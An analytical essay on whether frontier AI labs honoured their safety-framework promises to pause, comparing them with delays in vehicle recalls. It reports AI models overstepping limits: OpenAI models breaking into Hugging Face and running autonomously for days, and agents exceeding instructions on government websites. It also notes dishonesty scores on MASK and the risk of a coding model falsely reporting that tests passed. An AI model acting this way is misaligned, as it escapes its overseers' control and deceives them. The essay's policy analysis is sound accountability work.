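As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework it announced more than three months earlier. The posts from October 7 to November 9 on its *Safety* news page cover a new tool for tracking and stopping AI jobs, but no new framework. On November 18 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its protections from training to release. The April 2025 wording therefore seems to remain OpenAI's public rule on halting at the Critical threshold.

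The guidelines on safety documentation for training runs that OpenAI published on September 28 are the best indication of what might replace it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report in Chinese by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), describes the proposed procedure. The team responsible for a run makes the case that it is safe, and someone outside the team looks for weaknesses and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

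Under the guidelines, a training run also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert within a set time. OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready to pause every affected run if it discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

The guidelines would be stronger than the halt at Critical in some respects. Continuing a run would require a positive argument, whether or not a model had crossed a threshold, and an unanswered alert would stop the run without anyone having to make an unwelcome decision. The veto would also make it harder for one executive to push a run through. But all the reviewers with a veto would still work for OpenAI. In September the company was putting the guidelines into practice internally and expected to keep changing them, so outsiders can't yet hold it to them as firmly as to a published commitment.

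### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not tie the delay to any incident, whereas OpenAI's training pauses in July and September both followed incidents. If Anthropic acted on evidence of a future danger, its delay fits the purpose of an if-then commitment more closely than OpenAI's pauses did.

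Anthropic had more freedom than OpenAI to decide whether to stop, because it had dropped its earlier promise to pause in February. Its remaining promise applies only under conditions about its rivals. Unless Anthropic believed it met those conditions, its policy did not require the delay, and the delay would be a voluntary precaution rather than the result of a triggered stop condition.

A minimum length is easy to check. If Anthropic resumes before January 11, 2027, six weeks after the announcement, it will have broken its word. But time alone doesn't make a model safer, so a board member would also want to know what evidence led to the delay, what the company has to achieve before the delay ends, and who will judge whether it has.

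The table compares the declared thresholds with the stops that followed incidents or other concerns. In every case where a lab has resumed, it made that decision itself.

| Case | Trigger | Time to declaration | Length and scope of the stop | Who decided to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out its weapons threshold | Declared at launch | No announced stop | Not applicable |
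| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High for biology as a precaution | Declared at launch, about a month after an early warning | No announced stop | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | A break-in by another model | No threshold declared | Two weeks for some frontier training | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical for cybersecurity, then confirmed it | A few days of tests, then 25 days to confirm | Astra work below the new security standard, for varying periods; the largest run until August 28; release on September 3 | OpenAI |
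| OpenAI, training pause, September 2026 | Agents exceeded their instructions on government websites | No threshold declared | Training of its latest models, with no end date announced at the start | OpenAI, by its own stated condition |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Concerns about unauthorized behavior | No threshold declared | Release only, with no end date announced at the start | OpenAI |
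| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident named by its chief executive | Not known | At least six weeks | Still in its minimum period on December 5 |

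## Cases in which an AI lab's trigger was disputed, missed or removed

Between August 2025 and February 2026, three labs launched models that critics say triggered commitments in the labs' own frameworks that the labs did not keep. Meanwhile, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, and said that none of its models had required a pause up to that point.

Most of the accusations come from the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's case against OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. As a campaign group, the Midas Project has an incentive to read every framework strictly, so its accusations need checking against what the companies wrote.

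### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the High level for cybersecurity. The worry is that a model with strong hacking skills, working inside OpenAI, could break out of the company's controls.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass all three of the company's hacking tests, which cover finding flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. The previous model had fallen short on consistency, though apparently not by much, since it scored 87 percent on the test OpenAI uses for that skill and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent. OpenAI wasn't certain that the new model had reached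 the High capability level, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out the safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI came close to conceding this in the system card. It had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex models, but not in real time, so it could not prevent harm this way. OpenAI wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, which its framework requires to show that its protections work.

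OpenAI answered that it didn't need those safeguards yet. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out many steps without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the same documents and replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

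OpenAI's reading has some basis in its 2025 framework, which includes the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". But those words are in the column that describes the risk, and the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. Another table in the framework already calls for a misalignment report on any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category, so the separate requirement for cybersecurity would add almost nothing if OpenAI's reading were right.

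The framework also lists a lack of autonomous ability among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a model is safe from misalignment. The more natural reading is therefore that a High rating requires OpenAI to argue that the model is safe, and that weak autonomy could be its argument. OpenAI instead treated weak autonomy as a reason not to make the argument at all. Its Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, so the question got some internal review, but without the report that the framework seems to require.

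The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. *Model Evaluation*, by the outside testing company Irregular, supports OpenAI. It reports that the model completed none of the simulated attacks from start to finish and lost track of its reasoning when an attack had several stages. But OpenAI's system card reports that US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. Both findings can be true, because making progress with experts nearby is easier than finishing an attack alone.

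OpenAI was also more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. It treated the model as High for hacking because it couldn't rule the ability out, but for autonomy it cited a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. If it had used the hacking standard for autonomy too, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the rule.

It is still unsettled whether OpenAI violated California's SB 53, which requires companies to follow their published frameworks and had been in force for about a month at the time. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Nolan, and no public ruling appears to have followed. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in a future version of the framework, but ten months later the disputed version still seems to be the public one. Since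 May, the company has also named a different document as its framework under the California law, so a similar complaint today would have to be based on that document.

The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model took part and reportedly operated on their own for days, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said this was clearly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions but promised a technical report.

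This charge is stronger than February's because it holds even if OpenAI interprets its framework correctly. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, and the break-in suggested that the second condition had been met too. The company might reply that the models were in a test, which isn't large-scale internal use, or that it learned how autonomous they were only from the break-in. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August is much closer to what critics had asked for in February, because staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

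Some experts argued that the models in the break-in had already reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the threshold, but noted that it covers unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating a few weeks later, to a different model, Astra. Whether OpenAI missed an earlier trigger depends on details of the attack and on how much a model has to demonstrate to meet the "all severity levels" condition.

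### Google's Deep Think

Google's framework commits the company to new risk evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

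Gallagher writes that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations, which had confirmed that it could launch Deep Think safely. One week after the Deep Think update, the company brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits. The Midas Project inferred that the new Deep Think had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, and that for seven days Google had cited tests of the wrong model.

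The group's inference is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. Gallagher also makes the jump in the score look too large by comparing Deep Think with the ordinary model. The previous version of Deep Think, which also took extra time to reason, would be a fairer baseline. And a model can become much better at abstract puzzles without becoming more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

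Google's first answer was still weak, because the quoted promise depends on how much performance has improved, and giving an old model more time to think can improve performance a lot. If Google thought the framework didn't cover new reasoning modes, it could have cited the passage that excludes them.

If Google did run new tests, as its second answer suggests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model and failed only to publish the results. But "safety evaluations" could mean tests for the dangerous capabilities in the framework or routine checks for offensive answers, and outsiders can't tell which. Google could settle most of the dispute by saying which model Deep Think was running on and publishing the tests with their dates.

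### xAI's 50 percent limit

xAI is the only one of the three companies accused of exceeding a number. Its framework of August 2025 said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it believes when a user puts pressure on it. The framework itself was about six months late. In February 2025 xAI had published a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders.

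One week after publishing the full version, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9 percent. The company said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding.

This argument has some merit, because MASK tests statements in conversation, and a tool that mostly edits software has fewer chances to deceive people in that way. Gallagher says the danger is arguably greater for a coding model, because it takes actions as well as answering questions. A model that falsely reports that its code passed every test could do real damage before anyone checked.

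Whichever of them is right about the danger, xAI's answer would be much more convincing if the exemption had been in the framework before the model was tested. A numerical limit is useful because nobody has to argue about it afterward, but a company that can decide which models the limit covers after seeing the score has as much discretion as one that promises only to avoid "unreasonable" risk. Unless the August framework contains an exemption that Gallagher leaves out, this is the clearest example among the three cases of a lab meeting its own trigger and going ahead.

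xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score of 49 percent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be a rate of dishonesty, since she also describes it as just below the limit. The score is suspiciously convenient, but a single result can't show whether xAI made the model more honest or only trained it to do well on this particular test. Chance matters too. If the test had 1,000 questions, a score of 49 percent would have a margin of error of about 3 points in either direction, so another run might have put the same model over the limit. To find out, an outsider would have to test the model on new questions of the same kind.

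### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The policy had an exception from the start, and GovAI describes how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. The second version broadened the exception to cover a far more ordinary situation, through the clause about rivals that lacked equivalent safeguards.

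Anthropic defined the safeguards for its early levels in detail but left those for the later levels largely undefined, because it expected to know more by the time it needed them. It had therefore committed to pausing if it lacked certain safeguards, without specifying what they were.

Many people nevertheless took the promise to be firm. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy presented such policies as a better form of the pause that some activists were demanding. Critics later said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding. GovAI concluded that Anthropic had given that impression and failed to correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, also accepts that the company was responsible for the impression.

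On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the promise for three reasons, which it said added up to a structural problem. It said that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had become more interested in competing over AI than in making it safe, and that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed at higher levels. On the last point, it cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

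The company's tests for biological weapons risk illustrate the first reason. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It then supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the risk was high, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. But GovAI notes that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it broke the promises that remain unconditional.

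The rewrite also raised the threshold for automated AI research.

| Version | Threshold | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 24, 2026, first threshold | A model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level |
| Before February 24, 2026, second threshold | A model could dramatically speed up AI progress | Apply stronger security, which people generally understood to mean protection against state-backed theft |
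| From February 24, 2026 | A model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one | Pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap |

The new threshold is essentially the same as the second threshold in the old policy. A model that could replace a junior researcher but did not double the pace of progress would have crossed a threshold under the old policy but not under the new one.

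Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the old first threshold, by its own account rather subjectively, and abolished that threshold later the same month, before it had to judge the next model. The timing looks suspicious, but Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before Opus 4.6 came out, so that model probably did not prompt it. It is harder to say whether the approach of the threshold affected when the company finished the rewrite.

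### Karnofsky's case against the old policy

Karnofsky's main argument should concern anyone who relies on a lab to assess itself. He thought Anthropic could not realistically build the security that the higher thresholds seemed to require in time unless it paused, perhaps for years, or slowed down to much the same effect. Declaring that a model had reached one of those thresholds could therefore have greatly harmed the company. He also saw little public benefit in doing so, because rivals would have carried on and the evidence of danger would have been too weak to persuade governments.

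As a result, he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. He thinks a company can assess its models more honestly if the assessment doesn't commit it to something it considers senseless.

His claim that there was pressure is more credible than his claim that nobody gave in to it. He was in a good position to notice the pressure, and companies don't usually disclose that their risk assessments were under pressure, although the claim does help to justify the rewrite he led. But people who want a particular answer often don't notice that they have lowered their standards, and he works for the company whose judgments he is defending. To check the second claim, an outsider would need to see the test results and the internal disagreements about them, especially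 for Opus 4.6.

If Karnofsky is right, a harsher consequence makes a lab less likely to admit that it has met the condition. Suppose ten models reach a threshold over several years. A lab that has to pause each time might admit to four and pause for those, while the other six dangerous models go ahead without warning. A lab that only has to publish a report might admit to nine and pause for none. Requiring only a report is better if governments, customers or other labs act on the reports, and worse if they ignore them. Anthropic's account of the political climate suggests that the reports might be ignored. GovAI says that a company that blames the lack of collective action should push harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

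Instead of removing the consequence, Anthropic could also have kept the pause and given the judgment to someone whom a pause would not hurt. It said that it was running pilots of outside review, and Karnofsky described such review as too experimental to commit to earlier. That may be true, but Anthropic still judges its own models, with less at stake in each judgment.

Karnofsky has evidence that a less drastic rule can work. The 2023 policy led Anthropic to build filters against help with biological weapons, which needed cooperation from many parts of the company, and he doubts that this would have happened otherwise. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The same evidence could also mean that Anthropic kept the commitments that required little sacrifice and dropped the ones that would have required a lot. The company itself says that it met the earlier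 standard at reasonable cost.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay on the change, argues that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if another company releases one first. It says many people now expect the company to make some effort, but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business plans. Other critics say that people made career decisions because of the promise, and that it was never a commitment if the company could delete it whenever it became inconvenient. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments", but praised its safety framework as comparatively detailed.

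Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision, and that he had expected the first version to change a lot. He wants people to judge a revision on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is dishonorable. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

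GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic had three options once it believed it couldn't meet its own standards alone. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. But they also saw a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and a report of high risk would not get the same attention.

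On the public record, Anthropic never declared a threshold reached and then carried on without the safeguards it had promised, so in a narrow sense it did not break the promise. But Anthropic withdrew the promise when it was becoming likely to matter. Karnofsky says that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. A promise to stop is valuable mainly because it still holds when stopping has become difficult, so someone who had relied on this one would be in much the same position as if the company had broken it.

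Karnofsky also wrote that he didn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra six months later is a partial counterexample, although it lasted only weeks and had other causes.

### Promises to the White House

Disputes like these become public because something seems to have gone wrong, so they can't show how often AI companies keep their promises. A broader study covers a different kind of promise, the eight voluntary commitments that companies began making to the White House in 2023. These commitments include testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do.

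In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies' disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

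These scores reflect only public evidence of what a company did. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero. Companies have sensible reasons not to publish details of their security, so the true rate of compliance is probably higher than the scores. None of the eight commitments required a company to stop anything, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a company would hold back a finished model.

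## Why firms delay, and whether the same reasons apply to AI labs

A stop condition, unlike the White House commitments, can force a company to choose between keeping its word and selling a finished product. Some firms delay stopping because they benefit from waiting, and others delay without anyone deciding to.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a firm knows it has met its stop condition. Stopping now would cost $500 million, while carrying on would cost $1.2 billion in fines, lawsuits and lost customers if someone found out. A firm that weighs only money stops if stopping costs less than the expected cost of carrying on, which is the chance of discovery times $1.2 billion. At a 30 percent chance the expected cost is $360 million, so the firm carries on, but at 60 percent it is $720 million, so the firm stops. The break-even chance is 500 / 1,200, or about 42 percent.

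Slow punishment makes waiting more attractive. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) describes how Toyota paid $1.2 billion in 2014 to settle a criminal charge over cars that accelerated on their own, a problem it had known about in 2007. A firm that earns 8 percent a year on its money needs only about $700 million today to pay a $1.2 billion bill in seven years. Even with a 60 percent chance of discovery, the expected cost today is only $420 million, so the firm in the example waits.

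Some penalties are too small to matter. Lin (2023), in *A Summary to the Paper "Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle"*, describes a Taiwanese drinks company that received 122 complaints about its most popular soda in July 2018 and didn't recall it until November. The fines totaled NT$2.2 million, less than NT$1 for each of the 2.35 million bottles the company sold from July to September.

Publicity can also discourage a firm from speaking up early. NHTSA announces its investigations of suspected car defects, while the British regulator announces a defect only after confirming it. Cho and colleagues modeled both policies. Under either, a carmaker has an incentive to hide a defect that probably exists but would do only moderate harm. Under the American policy, it also has an incentive to hide a more harmful defect that may not exist, because buyers will stay away during the investigation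 even if the suspicion proves false. The researchers point out that most of the recent well-known cover-ups came to light in the United States, not Britain. This is weak support for the model, because Britain may just be worse at discovering cover-ups.

### Choosing how hard to look

A firm often doesn't know whether it has met its stop condition, and it can decide how hard to investigate. *Before It's Too Late* (Mao, Dong and Lee) models a carmaker that notices a possible defect and investigates whether it is serious enough for a recall. Spending more on the investigation brings an answer sooner. If the defect is serious, the carmaker then chooses when to announce the recall. Meanwhile, the car's sales rise as early buyers influence others, and then they peak and decline.

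Suppose the carmaker sells 10,000 cars a month at a profit of $3,000 each, and a recall would cut sales by a quarter. Each month of delay preserves 2,500 sales, worth $7.5 million in profit, but adds 10,000 defective cars to the eventual recall. If each repair costs $100, the extra repairs cost $1 million, so delay is profitable unless it also adds more than $6.5 million a month in penalties and injury claims. If each repair costs $1,000, the extra repairs cost $10 million, and an immediate recall is cheaper.

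Only some firms in the model delay. A carmaker considers delaying a recall when it earns a lot on each car compared with the cost of a recall and media coverage of the recall would badly hurt sales. It has more reason to delay if it notices the defect early in the car's life, because it has more future sales to protect. Noticing a defect sooner therefore doesn't always lead to an earlier recall.

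The more troubling result is that a carmaker that would delay the recall anyway puts less effort into investigating, because it gains little from an early answer. It cuts that effort further as a recall becomes more likely, and it spends nothing on speeding up the investigation if the defect is certain to be serious. The carmaker may even prolong the investigation if the regulator penalizes only the time between the end of the investigation and the recall. American car law creates a similar incentive, because the five-day deadline starts only when the carmaker decides that there is a safety defect. If AI labs follow the same logic, they will test least thoroughly when they most expect a model to cross a threshold.

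Mao, Dong and Lee report that data from the car industry support their model. An earlier version, *Product Recall Delay and Product Cycle* (Dong, Lee and Mao, 2018), found that recalls had a significant effect on a car's later sales only if they came early in its life. According to Lin, the data covered 529 car models sold in the United States between January 2012 and August 2015, and the researchers compared how sales changed after a recall with sales of models that had none. This finding shows that carmakers have a motive to delay early recalls, but not that they act on it. Xie's finding that carmakers put off large recalls when they had debt to refinance is better evidence of actual delay.

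### Delay without bad faith

Even a firm that wants to stop on time may struggle to tell whether it should. Jason Miller, who co-wrote the study of recall clusters, said that it is often "not clear cut" whether a carmaker should have announced a recall, according to MotorBiscuit's *Why Are Recall Announcements Being Delayed by Automakers*. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own thresholds but applied the safeguards anyway, so ambiguity doesn't have to cause delay if a firm has decided in advance what to do when it is unsure.

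Ni and Huang (2018) note in *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry* that firms also have other goals during a recall, and that these often conflict. A team that has to find the right repair, get the parts and avoid alarming owners unnecessarily can miss a deadline even while working hard on all three.

When several committees share a decision, each can reasonably ask for more analysis. Suppose a case has to pass five committees that meet monthly, and each sends it back once with a question. The decision takes about ten months even if someone answers every question by the next meeting. Valukas, who investigated the ignition switch for GM's board, described what people at the company called the "GM salute", in which they crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that someone else was responsible. AI labs seem less prone to this for now. OpenAI needed only a few days of tests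 to conclude that Astra might be Critical, and one person there can make the final decision.

People can also get used to warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book about the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in 1986. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the boosters on earlier shuttle flights. Each time a shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers found it easier to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

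AI labs may be especially vulnerable to a gradual rise in danger, because they release models often and each is usually only somewhat more capable than the last. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), METR's policy director worried about this "frog-boiling effect", in which no single step sets off an alarm, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A fixed threshold helps only if the lab compares each model with the threshold and not with the previous model.

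Fear of moving first can be part calculation and part honest mistake. A carmaker may wait for a rival's recall to protect its share price, the motive given in Mendoza College of Business' *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*. But an engineer might also sincerely think the evidence must be weak if no rival with a similar part has acted on it.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Labs tend to call for restraint together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on a Saturday in September 2026. On November 30, OpenAI published its own proposals a few hours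 after Anthropic's chief executive called for new limits, according to 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). These clusters resemble those of carmakers, although none of the labs had to admit to a fault.

### Where AI labs have more reason to delay

If drug makers and carmakers delay even though the law binds them, AI labs might delay at least as much, depending on how the labs' situation differs.

The labs face weaker laws. Geng and Shi (2024), who studied car recalls in China and found too few of them, conclude from their model that stronger regulation always makes a recall more likely, while the effect of market pressure depends on how likely people are to detect the defect. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly change the decision of the firm in the first example, even if discovery were certain. It is also hard to show that a lab has broken a vague promise, as *Evaluating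 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out.

AI labs have not reliably kept even a promise that costs far less than a pause. Twenty companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but eight of them had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The paper also cites Jonas Schuett's argument that because pausing is so expensive, labs have a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

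A lab's missed trigger is also probably less likely to be discovered than a defect in a car. People died in cars with GM's faulty switch, and a lawsuit over one of those deaths helped expose the defect. A model can cross a capability threshold without hurting anyone, and if someone does use it in an attack, investigators may never learn how much it helped.

Manpreet Hora and colleagues studied recalls in the American toy industry and found that companies took longer over preventive recalls than over those that reacted to harm (summarized in strategy+business, *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*). This may be because evidence is clearer once someone is hurt, rather than because companies are more reluctant beforehand. Either way, a lab that honors a capability threshold would face the slower kind of decision, because it is always acting preventively.

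A pause sets a lab back against its rivals more than it does most carmakers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab leads by three months, a six-week pause uses up half its lead. The same delay also loses more progress as development speeds up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). At that rate, a six-week pause loses about as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have the year before.

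Labs can also rewrite their own thresholds. GM's staff could classify a stall as an inconvenience, but they couldn't amend the law on safety defects. After replacing its policy in February 2026, Anthropic revised it four more times in under five months. Most of those changes may have been harmless, but a firm that can change its rule has a third option besides stopping and waiting, and this option leaves no broken promise to discover. Suppose rewriting the rule would cost the firm in the first example $100 million in lost trust. That is less than the $500 million cost of stopping, or the $360 million cost of waiting when the chance of discovery is 30 percent.

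### Where AI labs have less reason to delay

Labs make far fewer threshold decisions than carmakers make recall decisions, and journalists and campaign groups examine the ones they know about. This attention probably influences what labs decide. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, argue that the amount of news coverage influences how readily firms recall products without a regulator's involvement. They also argue that favorable coverage of a product's safety weakens this influence, because managers worry less about reports of defects. A lab with a good reputation for safety might therefore feel less pressure from bad news than its rivals do. Outsiders can also examine only the models they know exist, which excludes much of what a lab tests in private.

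Many people who work at labs care about the danger. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Employees who care may also object to a bad decision, resign or talk to a journalist, which makes the decision more likely to be discovered. But staff who believe their own lab is the most careful also have a reason to keep going, because a pause could give the lead to a lab they trust less.

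A lab may also gain something from stopping. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, according to ABC News, whereas a recall usually lowers a carmaker's share price. The price may have risen for other reasons, especially since the shares had been trading for less than two weeks. Suppose the firm in the first example would gain $200 million in reputation by stopping. Its net cost of stopping would fall to $300 million, and it would stop even at a 30 percent chance of discovery.

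Users may be harder to impress than investors. 凤凰网 reports that commenters mocked the announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI, and that one hoped Google would crush both companies. A few hostile comments are weak evidence of public opinion, but they suggest that a lab can't count on users' approval if it slows down.

OpenAI's declaration about Astra is the hardest fact to explain if the firm weighs only money. OpenAI announced a possible Critical rating while the model was unreleased and the evidence was preliminary. Cho and colleagues would expect a carmaker to keep quiet in roughly this situation, because the danger was serious but uncertain and the announcement was public.

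A financial explanation is still possible. OpenAI intended to release Astra, and customers and outside testers would have noticed its hacking skills soon afterward, so the chance of discovery was high. If that explains OpenAI's behavior, the case gives no reason to expect the same from a lab that keeps a model for its own use.

We therefore can't expect AI labs to match the figures from other industries, such as the 10 percent of drug reports that were late or the 19 months that carmakers took in investigated cases. But the tendency to judge evidence more slowly when the conclusion would cost the firm money does carry over, because labs have the same motive and mostly weaker outside checks.

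### Whether labs keep only the promises they can afford

A more specific hypothesis is that labs declare a condition met when they can manage the required response, and rewrite the condition when they can't. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for its February rewrite, saying that it could manage the earlier safeguards but might be unable to achieve the later ones alone. It chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels" rather than define the later safeguards so loosely that compliance would be easy, which it thought would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

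The table sets the hypothesis against the main cases.

| Case | What the promise required | What the lab did | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Safeguards that were ready | Applied them and released the model | Yes |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Safeguards that were ready | Applied them and released the product | Yes |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Holding back a finished model | Released it and said the limit didn't apply | Partly |
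| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | On critics' reading, safeguards it lacked | Released it and read the rule more narrowly | Partly |
| Google, Deep Think, February 2026 | On critics' reading, new risk evaluations | Released it and at first cited the old evaluations | No, if the critics are right |
| Anthropic, policy rewrite, February 2026 | Possibly a pause of years at higher thresholds | Removed the promise before reaching them | Yes |
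| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | A halt until it had specified new safeguards | Declared the threshold and paused some work for weeks | Unclear |
| Anthropic, delay, November 2026 | Apparently nothing | Delayed training by at least six weeks | No |

xAI and the OpenAI coding model fit only partly because neither company rewrote its rule before the release. Each interpreted the rule so that it didn't apply. A broader version of the hypothesis would count this as another way to avoid an expensive response, but the broader the hypothesis becomes, the harder it is to refute.

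Astra could support either side. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it still declared that the threshold had been reached. However, some of that cost came from the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI interpreted the required halt in a way that let secure work continue. Nobody knows whether it would have made the declaration if that had meant stopping all development for a year.

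Anthropic's November delay is better evidence against the idea that labs stop only when they have little to lose. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley noted another sacrifice, that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to safety work.

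Even so, the delay came less than two weeks after Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market, so the company could afford a pause better than most labs. The carmakers that put off recalls were those with debt coming due, and a lab short of money might likewise put off a pause.

Anthropic also accepted a much smaller restriction alone than it wants for the whole industry. According to 凤凰网, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Amodei argues that even 14 days would prevent the tightest loop, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. He also wants the law to block training or deployment when a model reaches certain thresholds without better safety measures, which resembles the promise Anthropic gave up in February.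 One would expect this pattern from a company that supports a burdensome rule if its rivals have to follow it too.

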